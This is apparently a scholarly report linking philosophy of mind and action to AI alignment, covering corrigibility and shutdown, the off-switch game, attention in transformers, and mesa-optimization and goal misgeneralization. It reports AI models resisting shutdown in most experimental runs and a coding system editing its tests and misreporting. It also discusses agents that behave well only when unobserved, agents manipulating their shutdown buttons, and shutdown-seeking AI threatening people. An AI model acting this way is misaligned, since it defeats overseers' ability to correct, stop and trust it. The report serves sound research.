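If the delivery is worth 20 and shutdown 10, the correction *f* is 10. If the delivery's value falls to 4, *f* is −6. Either way, the robot's expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any of its score to change the chance of a press. By the time someone presses the button, the robot's first action has already fixed *f*, so it still does best by shutting down.

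The correction *f* compensates the robot for too much. Suppose the robot is writing software for heavy machinery and can save effort worth 0.01 by leaving out the stop command. If someone then presses the button, the machinery will keep running, an outcome worth −1,000 under *U*ₛ. Because *f* cancels that loss, the robot leaves out the command and violates the fourth condition.

The robot also acts as if nobody will ever press the button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. That is worth 10, because the button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, and the correction makes a press worth just as much. They liken this to "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in criticizing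 evidential decision theory. An agent that can't reach its own button might do something destructive after bad luck to get people to press it.

"Corrigibility" (2015) presents no design that meets all its requirements. Even defining shutdown is hard, since a robot that stops all its machinery at once may endanger people nearby.

### Rorty's incorrigible reports

Philosophers of mind already had a use for the word "incorrigible". In *Incorrigibility as the mark of the mental* (1970), Richard Rorty argued that mental states differ from everything else in that people's reports about them are incorrigible. If someone sincerely says that she is in pain, we don't let anyone else's evidence overrule her. Rorty thought that reports of beliefs, desires and intentions were almost as secure. He believed this practice could change, and later compared being mental to being a capital crime, a status that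 new legislation can abolish. More recently, Tortoreto's *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility* (2024) compares Rorty's idea with Katalin Farkas's view that a state is mental if its bearer has privileged access to it.

Soares and colleagues don't cite Rorty, and their usage is closer to everyday English, in which an incorrigible liar is one nobody can reform. A philosopher who reads that advanced AI will be incorrigible by default might therefore conclude that it will have a mind and that we will have to accept its reports about itself. An alignment researcher who reads that thoughts are incorrigible might conclude that minds resist change.

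Suppose the coding system that edited its tests says it misread the request. Rorty would ask whether engineers may overrule that statement, perhaps after examining the system's internal activity. Soares would ask whether the system lets them retrain it. If it accepted retraining but the engineers couldn't check its statement, they would have trouble knowing what to correct.

### Bratman, Raz and Frankfurt on correction

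Philosophers have also written about when an agent should give way, though not about shutdown buttons. Soares and colleagues do not cite Bratman, Frankfurt or Joseph Raz, so the comparisons with them here are this report's own inferences.

A shutdown command could be one of the triggers for the override in Bratman's robot, but the override only makes the robot reconsider its plan. If its goals stay the same, the robot may decide to carry on, and may be right to do so by its own standards.

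Raz comes closer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the decision should reflect the reasons on each side, and it then replaces those reasons. Someone who weighs the decision against his own view of the case has misunderstood what arbitration is for. Raz called such a directive pre-emptive. A penalty in a utility function isn't pre-emptive, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. On Raz's model, an agent that accepted a shutdown command as authoritative wouldn't weigh it against the value of finishing the job.

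Raz also held that this kind of authority is normally justified when people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Human authority over a machine with better judgement than ours would not meet this condition, and alignment writers worried most about such machines. A defender of human oversight can reply that until people can check a machine's judgement, neither they nor perhaps the machine should assume that it is better.

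Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires suggests another design, an agent that wants its goals to move it only as long as its programmers endorse them. Soares and colleagues hope for something similar, a system that in some sense understands that "it may be flawed". However, the ordinary utility maximizer they describe already has a desire about its goals, because it wants to keep them. Adding such a desire helps only if it is the right one, and training that gets a goal wrong could get the desire about that goal wrong too.

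### The off-switch game

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues offered a reason for a machine to accept shutdown without a special rule about off switches. In their off-switch game, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are, which gives it a reason to wait.

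Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If she knows what she wants and stops only a bad plan, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. In general, if *u* is the plan's value to her,

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0),

so the robot never loses by waiting for a human who decides correctly.

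The robot defers because her decision gives it information. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth 7 − 10*q*, and the robot should stop deferring once *q* exceeds 0.3. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) cites Sven Neth as a critic of this approach. Neth argues that an AI agent might not value learning what people want, and might fail to learn what they actually prefer.

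*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that both players see everything. Even when the human is rational and both players share the same payoffs, private information can lead the AI to avoid shutdown. For example, a robot that has seen someone mop up a spill may expect a person who hasn't seen this to stop it needlessly. Carrying on may serve that person well, but they can't tell this case from one in which the robot is wrong.

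Russell's proposal still ties the machine to what people want, and people sometimes want bad things. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) therefore argues that a machine should also reason about which ends are good. Wright and Sparks think this would explain why the machine should be uncertain about our ends, whereas in Russell's account the uncertainty is ad hoc. Their proposal might produce better goals, but it doesn't guarantee deference, since a machine that judges ends may decide that a human correction is mistaken.

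### Thornley's neutral agents

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks decision theorists to do "constructive decision theory", which studies how we want artificial agents to behave and how to build them so that they do. He proves three theorems about why shutdown is difficult, each under stated conditions:

- An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
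- A useful agent will often have such a preference. Suppose a research agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run.
- A patient agent will pay to get its way. One that would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first will give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown in the second.

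Training an agent to have an aversion to tampering with its shutdown button may not be enough. It might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it met in training, and then try one it hadn't met, such as building a decoy button. Its aversion might also be too weak to stop it when tampering offers an unusually large benefit.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) uses incomplete preferences instead. The agent has preferences between possible "lives" of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. Even an agent that cares only about paperclips would then try to make more of them in the time it has, but wouldn't give anything up to get more time. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents with a reward that falls when they keep choosing lives of the same length, and the method works well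 on simple agents.

In Thornley's special sense of "preference", an agent prefers *X* to *Y* if it would always choose *X*, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A philosopher might object that people can choose at random for other reasons, but Thornley isn't trying to analyze the ordinary notion. He himself links his work to the philosophy of planning. His agents avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan, which he calls resolute choice, after McClennen. Some philosophers consider this irrational, and Thornley replies that it only has to be possible for a machine. Bratman had made much the same concession to McClennen.

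Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent less useful. In one simple game, an agent collects coins and can press a button that extends play from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it to reach both coins. A neutral agent extends the game only some of the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the designers wanted the agent to be indifferent to staying on. Thorstad asks whether the danger is great enough to justify the loss.

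He thinks the existing arguments don't show this. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. Thornley's first theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request is also evidence that continuing may be harmful, so an agent that cares even imperfectly about people may change its mind when it is asked. Thornley designed his proposal for cases in which training has failed to produce that care, so much of their disagreement is about how badly training is likely to fail.

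The experiments don't settle this. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test of three models by a Google DeepMind team, explaining *how* to comply eliminated the resistance. This suggests that the models often put the assigned task first because nobody had made the priorities clear, but it is little evidence of how a later system with strong goals of its own would behave.

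### An AI that wants to be off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal and making that goal hard to reach. People might lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by codes and offer the AI access in exchange for useful work. If the AI learned to hack, it would crack the codes and turn itself off. Once off, it couldn't keep checking whether it had met its goal, as Bostrom's paperclip counter could.

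This design carries the risk in the second row of the table above, because an AI that wants someone to press its button may threaten or harm people until they do. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. Whether they are right determines whether the tripwire is safer than the behaviour it is meant to catch. They wrote a draft for the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship, where Thornley wrote about coherence, and it appeared on the Alignment Forum before the journal version.

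### Compliance that nobody can check

An agent might accept correction only when it expects someone to notice. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, compare two email agents. One never discloses private messages, while the other discloses them when it thinks nobody is reviewing its traffic. If both agents behave identically whenever they are scored in training, reinforcement learning will treat them identically. Hidden tests don't solve this problem because they are scored too.

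Giving the model a written rule doesn't solve the problem either. One model may treat the rule as authoritative, and another may use it as a clue to what earns reward. This is close to Raz's distinction between a directive that replaces other reasons and one that is just another consideration, though Baum and colleagues don't cite him. They also argue that a trained model can register only how strongly considerations count, not which should yield to which. That conclusion seems hasty, since a network might learn to behave as if some considerations took priority. The point about scored behaviour doesn't depend on this further claim.

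Baum and colleagues conclude that designers should enforce the most important prohibitions with safeguards outside the model that make the forbidden action impossible. Soares and colleagues had warned against relying on such safeguards, because a system that has an incentive to resist may find a way around them. The two approaches can work together for today's systems, but an external barrier doesn't make an agent corrigible in the 2015 sense.

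### Anthropic's reason for deference

Anthropic gives its models an argument for deference. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduces a document that the company uses in training and that mostly explains the reasons behind its guidance. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, ahead of ethics, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. The stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Claude may still disagree and refuse work it considers unethical, so the deference expected of it is narrower than obedience.

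This reason resembles what Soares and colleagues hoped for, a system that takes its own possible flaws into account. It also fits Raz's account fairly well, though Anthropic doesn't present it that way. Claude can let a directive decide how it responds to a shutdown while keeping its own beliefs about it, and the case for deferring may weaken as people become better able to check Claude's judgement. But a model with flawed values might reject the argument, so the argument can't be the only safeguard against resistance. And if Baum and colleagues are right, good behaviour under observation won't show whether Claude has accepted the priority or only learned when to follow it.

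Philosophers could help Anthropic work out when an agent should accept a correction it believes is mistaken, and what would have to change before it no longer should. Alignment researchers could help philosophers find out whether an agent can keep treating a directive as a replacement for its own reasons when the directive would defeat one of its strong goals. Raz could ask this only about people, whose goals nobody can set in advance.

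## Attention in philosophy and machine learning, 2010–2026

Philosophers and alignment researchers arrived at "incorrigible" and "corrigible" separately, but machine-learning researchers deliberately borrowed "attention", an everyday word for something people do, to name one step in a calculation. Nearly every large language model now contains that step, so the alignment community inherited the word along with the systems it studies. In the same years, philosophers were developing several rival theories of attention in people.

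### Selection, unison and priority

Since the 1950s, most psychologists have thought that the brain uses attention to select what to process because it can't process everything that reaches the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* describes experiments from the 1970s by Ulric Neisser and colleagues that count against the simplest versions of this view. In these experiments, people with enough practice could do two demanding tasks at once with little interference. In 1987, Odmar Neumann and Alan Allport separately proposed that people need to select mainly because they have to keep to one coherent course of action. *Attention is all they need* (2024) describes these proposals as part of a shift from ideas of processing capacity towards ideas of agency.

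Wayne Wu turned the proposal into a philosophical theory. Someone at a kitchen table sees a cup, a phone and a letter, and could grasp, push or ignore each. To drink her coffee, she has to connect the sight of the cup with the act of grasping. Wu calls this the many-many problem because there are many inputs and many possible acts. He holds that attention is the selection that solves it. If he is right, every action involves attention, so a theory that explains only how people form intentions would leave out part of how they carry them out.

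Carolyn Jennings and Bence Nanay object that someone who jumps at a loud noise hasn't selected jumping from among alternatives. Sebastian Watzl objects that people perform some habitual actions inattentively, even when they have to pick out a target. Wu replies that all these cases involve attention and selection, although the person may not notice the attention and may have settled the response in advance. This reply saves the theory but makes it hard to say what an action without attention would look like.

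According to Christopher Mole's cognitive unison theory (2010), a person attends to a task when the mental processes relevant to it work together on it and nothing irrelevant is going on. No particular process is attention, just as no extra player supplies an orchestra's unison. Someone who adds up a bill while wondering about dinner is attending only partly. Mole accepts that full attention is therefore rare. Yair Levy objects that listening always requires some attention but can still be more or less attentive, which he thinks the theory can't explain.

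Watzl's own account, from 2017, is broader than Wu's. *The Ethics of Attention* gives the example of a concert at which a listener's hearing of the drums has priority over her hearing of the solo, which has priority over her seeing the audience. For Watzl, to attend is to regulate such an ordering. A ringing phone can change the ordering against her will, and she can also change it on purpose. Watzl insists that attending is something the whole person does, although processes in the brain make it possible.

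In *The Attending Mind* (2020), Jennings argues that attention is evidence of a self. She treats attention as mental selection under the subject's control, and the subject as something more than the brain's separate processes.

All four philosophers connect attention with agency, but the study of attention has been isolated even within philosophy. In *Is attention a non-propositional attitude?*, Watzl describes a "surprising disconnect" between the study of attention and the study of other aspects of the mind, such as belief, desire and intention. He adds that much of the philosophy of action has had no room for attention. In *Human Attention as a Philosophical Problem*, Burnett (2025) argues that historical accidents have shaped, and perhaps distorted, what analytic philosophers say about attention. An engineer looking for a philosophical theory of attention in 2014 would not have found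 one in most books about action.

### A weighted average

In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were working on machine translation. Earlier neural systems compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. Their system could return to the original sentence for each word it produced and give some parts more weight than others. They described this as deciding which parts to pay attention to. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled that Bengio had suggested the name "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

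The transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, relies on this mechanism much more heavily. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, give the formula:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

For each word, or piece of a word, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. To compare a word's query with the key of each word it can draw on, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score. It divides each score by the square root of *d*ₖ, where *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key, to keep training stable. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model uses them to average the values.

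Suppose a model is processing "it" in "The robot dropped the vial because it was slippery". To keep the example simple, the model draws on only three earlier words, each with a key of four numbers and a value of one number. The figures are invented.

| Earlier word | Query times key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robot | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 10 |
| dropped | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
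| vial | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 20 |

To get the weights, softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the three results. The output is

0.245 × 10 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.665 × 20 = 15.75,

which is closer to the value for "vial" than to the other two. Nobody wrote a rule about pronouns. Training adjusted the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values until the model predicted text well.

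A transformer runs many of these calculations in parallel, in units called heads, and repeats the process in each layer. *Is GPT-4 conscious?* (2024) mistranslates "attention" when it infers from GPT-3's 96 attention heads that the model can attend to 96 parts of a prompt at once, far more than a person can. A single head can average over every word in the prompt, and several heads may give most of their weight to the same word. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, so 96 is the number of averages each layer computes in parallel, which has little to do with how many things a person can keep track of.

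### How much of attention the mechanism has

The weights resemble attention in one respect. They add up to 1, so giving more to "vial" leaves less for "robot". But "dropped" still contributes, with a weight of 0.09, and softmax never reduces a weight exactly to zero. Zhao and colleagues also point out that people select partly because their capacity is limited, while a transformer with enough computing power can process all of its input in parallel. In their view, a transformer's attention serves to extract relationships within the input, not to cope with limited capacity.

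Wu's theory fits the whole model better than it fits the part engineers call attention. The theory requires a link between an input and an act, but an attention head only weights inputs. The choice of the next word comes later, after many layers have combined their results. Something like the many-many problem applies to the whole model, since it can draw on thousands of words and could produce any of thousands next.

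The weights order the earlier words, which makes the match with Watzl look closer, but each head in each layer produces a separate ordering for every word, and nothing in the formula combines these into one ordering of what matters to the system. The formula also doesn't require a subject whose states are ordered, or the self that Jennings describes. For Mole, it is a mistake to look for attention in a single mechanism. The heads compute averages whether or not the model's output addresses the question, so their activity can't be what makes a performance attentive.

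Zhao and colleagues add that people direct their attention from the top down, according to their goals, while a transformer's attention weights depend entirely on data and past training. This contrast seems too sharp, because an instruction in the prompt is part of the data and can change which later words receive weight. *From Transformer to Biology* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer that learned to predict monkeys' choices in Pac-Man, and whose attention weights also matched where the monkeys looked. The first layer responded to how rewarding an object was, and the second to how objects related to Pac-Man. The second layer's response also depended on the state of the game, and the paper tentatively calls it top-down. The network matched the monkeys' gaze by learning to predict their choices, so the result doesn't show that the network, like the monkeys, had goals in the game.

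A more recent system comes closer to selecting for itself. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that specifies which part of a long document to read. The document is divided into numbered sections of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). To work out how long after its founding a company went public, the model might request section 2 for the founding date, then section 7 for the date of the share listing, and then subtract with the whole document hidden. A separate program reads these requests and blocks the other sections, so their attention weight is exactly zero.

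Across 15 tasks, this reduced the number of tokens the models drew on by 45.8% for Gemma-4-31B and 19.6% for Qwen-3.6-27B, while accuracy fell by 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points. These tasks suited the method, and on six other sets of material it lost accuracy or used more tokens. Ho and colleagues explained the procedure in the prompt instead of training the models to do it.

Here a system selects information for a task, and its selection affects what it does next. This could still count as attention even though people set the task and supplied the method, because a student who follows a teacher's advice on which chapter to read is still attending to the chapter. It is uncertain whether the model has any purpose that the selection serves, and the answer depends on what makes something an agent.

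### Networks that predict their own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed that the brain contains an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention that helps it control that attention. He compares the schema to the brain's model of the body, which helps control movement. On his theory, people also use the schema to work out what others are attending to. Several groups have tried to build something similar into neural networks.

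Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small transformers to sort images, for instance into golf balls and garbage trucks. Some of the networks were also trained to predict their own attention, a task that counted for 5% of their training score. A second network, the receiver, then learned to tell genuine records of the first network's attention from scrambled ones. Half the records were scrambled, so guessing would be right half the time.

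| | Receiver had a schema | Receiver had none |
|---|---|---|
| Sender had a schema | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
| Sender had none | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

A schema made a network somewhat better at judging another network's attention, but it had a much larger effect on how easily the network's own attention could be judged. It did not significantly change how well the networks sorted images or learned a second sorting task. Farrell and colleagues take this to mean that the benefit is specific to tasks about attention and doesn't come from simply adding components to the network.

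In a third experiment, pairs of networks took turns colouring an image and lost points when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema averaged a reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, apparently because it could predict its partner.

Self-prediction may not be the whole explanation. The networks with a schema could also switch off some of their attention scores, and the records they sent included these changes. A pattern with many zeros may be easier to tell from a scrambled one, and the second experiment doesn't rule this out. A better comparison would let both kinds of network switch scores off but require only one kind to predict the result.

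Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, put the schema inside the attention calculation. Their module compresses the attention scores into a limited set of learned patterns, rebuilds them and adds the result to the original scores before the model computes its weights. They report that image classifiers became more accurate and learned faster. Farrell and colleagues did not find these gains, but the designs differ too much for one result to refute the other. A module that compresses scores may help by removing noise, whether or not it counts as a model of attention.

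Drawing on Mole and Watzl, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues argue in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* that a better schema would represent how priorities change over time as well as what has priority now. They propose looking for such a representation inside a model, altering it, and checking whether both the model's priorities and its reports about them change as predicted. They present this as a test for consciousness, but it could not establish consciousness alone. It would be a good test of whether a model's statements about its own attention depend on the state they describe.

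There is little evidence that language models already control their attention in this way. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's recovery from an artificial distraction to attention control, but the best of five models visibly and successfully corrected itself in only 3.8% of responses.

### Montemayor's attentive machines

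In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor (2023) applies the philosophy of attention to alignment. He defines attention as a capacity to pick out information relevant to an agent's needs while suppressing the rest. He argues that the best way to align machines with people is through attention routines that satisfy similar needs.

Montemayor distinguishes intelligence from the reliable pursuit of a given goal. In his view, intelligence includes recognizing which problems matter, and a system that only optimizes a fixed goal doesn't do that. For example, a machine told to get coffee at once might crash into the coffee shop or throw the coffee at its owner. It would have done what it was told without noticing what the order left out.

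Montemayor's example of moral attention is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that helping is wrong. Finn does the right thing because Jim's dignity is more salient to him than that belief. A machine that took Finn's stated beliefs as instructions would have handed Jim over. Montemayor favors needs over preferences as a basis for alignment because people's needs are more alike, and he looks to international human rights agreements to protect them.

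He denies that transformers pay attention in his sense. GPT-3, his main example, has no needs of its own, and people supply the problems it works on. He distinguishes a system that only matches human results from one that also reaches them the way people do, by attending to what it needs. He argues that the second kind could know things without being conscious, but that moral agency requires consciousness, so a machine could at best simulate it.

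The coffee example is a fair objection to stated goals, since nobody can list everything a machine ought to notice. But it is possible to notice what matters to people without acting for their good, as a confidence trickster does when attending closely to a victim's needs. If the coding system that edited its tests had attended more carefully to how its developer would read its report, it might have served the developer worse, because it could have written a more convincing report.

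Montemayor can answer that the trickster's needs conflict with the victim's, whereas aligned machines would share ours. But sharing needs doesn't guarantee cooperation, since people who need the same food may fight over it. A machine that needed to keep itself running would also have the reason Omohundro described for resisting shutdown. Montemayor recognizes part of this difficulty when he says that a genuinely intelligent machine would be autonomous and therefore out of our control, while a machine under our control would only be automation. Soares and colleagues were looking for an option between these two. Montemayor's book gives alignment researchers a reason to doubt that one exists, but it doesn't rule one out.

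Montemayor draws on alignment writers, including Stuart Russell and Iason Gabriel. To use his proposal, alignment researchers would need a way to train a need into a machine or to measure whether it has one. Scoring a machine's results wouldn't be enough, because on his account two systems can succeed equally often when only one is attending. Baum and colleagues raised the same difficulty about two email agents that behave identically whenever someone scores them.

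Suppose the coding system's instructions forbid changing the tests, and engineers find large weights on those words just before it changes one. The weights show that the words contributed heavily to an average at that point, but not whether later layers used the result, or whether the system was trying to obey the instruction or get around it. Engineers can investigate whether later layers used the result by blocking the words and seeing if the behaviour changes. To investigate what the system was trying to do, they could ask Wu or Watzl what further changes in behaviour would show that it was selecting information for a purpose of its own.

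Engineers could also help with the dispute about habits. Wu thinks habitual actions involve attention that people may not notice, and introspection can't settle whether he is right. Engineers could take a network that has learned a routine, fix its attention weights so that they no longer respond to the input, and see whether the routine survives. The result would bear on the dispute only if Wu and Watzl first agreed on what in the network, if anything, counts as attending.

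## Mesa-optimization and where goals come from, from 2019

If a network selects information for a goal of its own, the obvious source of that goal is training. But a training objective is a standard for adjusting the network, and the network need not contain it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the alignment community's vocabulary for this problem. It distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what training has shaped it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every trained system has a purpose in this sense, but not necessarily a goal.

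### From one objective to two

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Whether something is an optimizer depends on how it works inside rather than on what it achieves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything, although its designer did.

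Their main terms build on this definition:

1. The *base optimizer* is the training procedure, which searches through possible settings of the network's numbers.
2. The *base objective* is the training objective, which it uses to compare those settings.
3. Training may produce a network that itself searches, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer*. Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below.
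4. The *mesa-objective* is the standard this network uses to compare plans. No programmer writes it. Training keeps it because it led to good scores.

After training, the network's choices no longer depend on the base objective. Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red, and is rewarded for reaching a door. The goal "reach something red" would have earned the same rewards, so in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer like this pseudo-aligned. They call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective *inner alignment*, and the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers want *outer alignment*. The maze illustrates an inner problem, because the reward was right but the agent learned a different goal. The coding system that edited its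 tests illustrates an outer problem, because its reward was as high for doctoring a test as for repairing the code.

Hubinger and colleagues tried to prevent some misreadings. They used "mesa-optimizer" to mean the network itself, not a second agent inside it, and they wanted to replace the earlier term "optimization daemon" partly because it sounded anthropomorphic. They also distinguished the mesa-objective from the *behavioral objective*, which an observer infers from what a system does. Even a brick has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like that brick, much as Shah's twitching robot maximizes some utility function.

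### Evolution and the wish for children

The paper's best-known illustration is evolution, which selects organisms, roughly, for passing on their genes. Plants mostly follow fixed responses, but human brains search for ways to reach goals, and few people have spreading their genes as a goal. A couple who decide against having children may be achieving their own goals very well while doing badly by evolution's standard. Hubinger and colleagues offered this as an evocative analogy and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), mutations are random, whereas training adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that reduces error.

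Philosophers had already used natural selection to explain purposes, and some reached a different conclusion from Hubinger's about what people desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes David Papineau's view that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. Critics object that people can want sex without wanting babies, even if selection favoured that desire because it led to babies. If Papineau's theory makes babies part of what the desire is for, a couple using contraception are frustrating their own desire. On Hubinger's account, they are satisfying it, and only the base objective goes unmet.

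### Proper functions and learned reasons

Ruth Millikan developed the most influential theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Its central notion is the proper function. Roughly, a thing has a proper function because earlier things of its type did something that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so pumping is the function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function and is failing at it. Millikan (1989) also allows for derived proper functions, which an item gets from the device that produced it, if that device performs its own proper function by producing such items.

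Functions are useful in a theory of the mind because something with a function can fail to perform it. This explains how a mental state that has the function of tracking something can be wrong, which would be impossible if mental states represented whatever caused them.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske used learning to explain how an animal can act for a reason. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks, the pellets taste good, and a link forms between that state and pecking, partly because the state goes with red pellets. Dretske concludes that the state now represents the pellets and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents. Dennett asked why learning should be necessary, when evolution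 or a designer could set up the same link. Without the learning requirement, though, a thermostat would count as an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

### A frog and a coin

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly but sometimes an inedible speck. Philosophers disagree about what the frog's visual state represents. Millikan looks at the system that uses the state to catch prey. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on her view the state represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a speck is mistaken. Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. A frog's eyes and brain can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for detecting it. On her view the state represents something small, dark and moving,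 and the frog has seen the speck correctly.

Jerry Fodor objected that if flies and dark specks always occurred together in the frog's habitat, selection couldn't favour responding to one over responding to the other. The usual reply is that selection is causal, which is why the heart's function is to pump and not to make a thumping sound. This reply only partly helps with the frog, because detecting the speck and swallowing the food both contributed to its ancestors' survival.

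Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created a similar ambiguity on purpose. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it appears to pursue something other than the reward.

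Counting coins is a poor way to detect this, because the agent often runs into one by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have collected slightly more only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, a component that estimates future reward to guide training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin had no discernible effect. The part of the agent that chose actions had therefore learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value being near the wall.

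| | Frog | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| What past success depended on | Eating food | Touching the coin |
| What it now responds to | Small, dark, moving things | Apparently, the way right |
| A case that separates the two | An inedible speck | A coin halfway along |
| What it does in that case | Snaps at the speck | Often runs past the coin |

The causal reply to Fodor gives a clear answer for CoinRun. The game rewarded touching the coin, not reaching the wall, so training kept the habit of running right because it led to coins. On an account like Millikan's, the habit has the function of getting coins, and it fails at that function when the agent runs past one. This may be correct, but Neander's question about what the system is sensitive to is more useful for predicting what the agent will do, and it is closer to what Langosco and colleagues mean by a goal. A philosopher who takes "goal"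 to mean function could easily misread "goal misgeneralization" as a claim that the agent's purpose changed when the coin moved, when the agent was probably following the same rule in both kinds of level.

Researchers can also change a network's history and train it again. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But more varied training doesn't always remove every ambiguity. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training reward hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered.

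### Butlin on which machines have goals

Butlin noticed that Dretske's conditions also fit AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learns to answer "panda" when it is in an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learns this because of that correlation. But it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin therefore requires that learning be sensitive to the consequences of the system's outputs. AlexNet gets the correct label after each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the system faces next, so an action that brings no immediate reward can be worth taking because it leads to reward later.

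Q-learning, one of the methods Butlin discusses, shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

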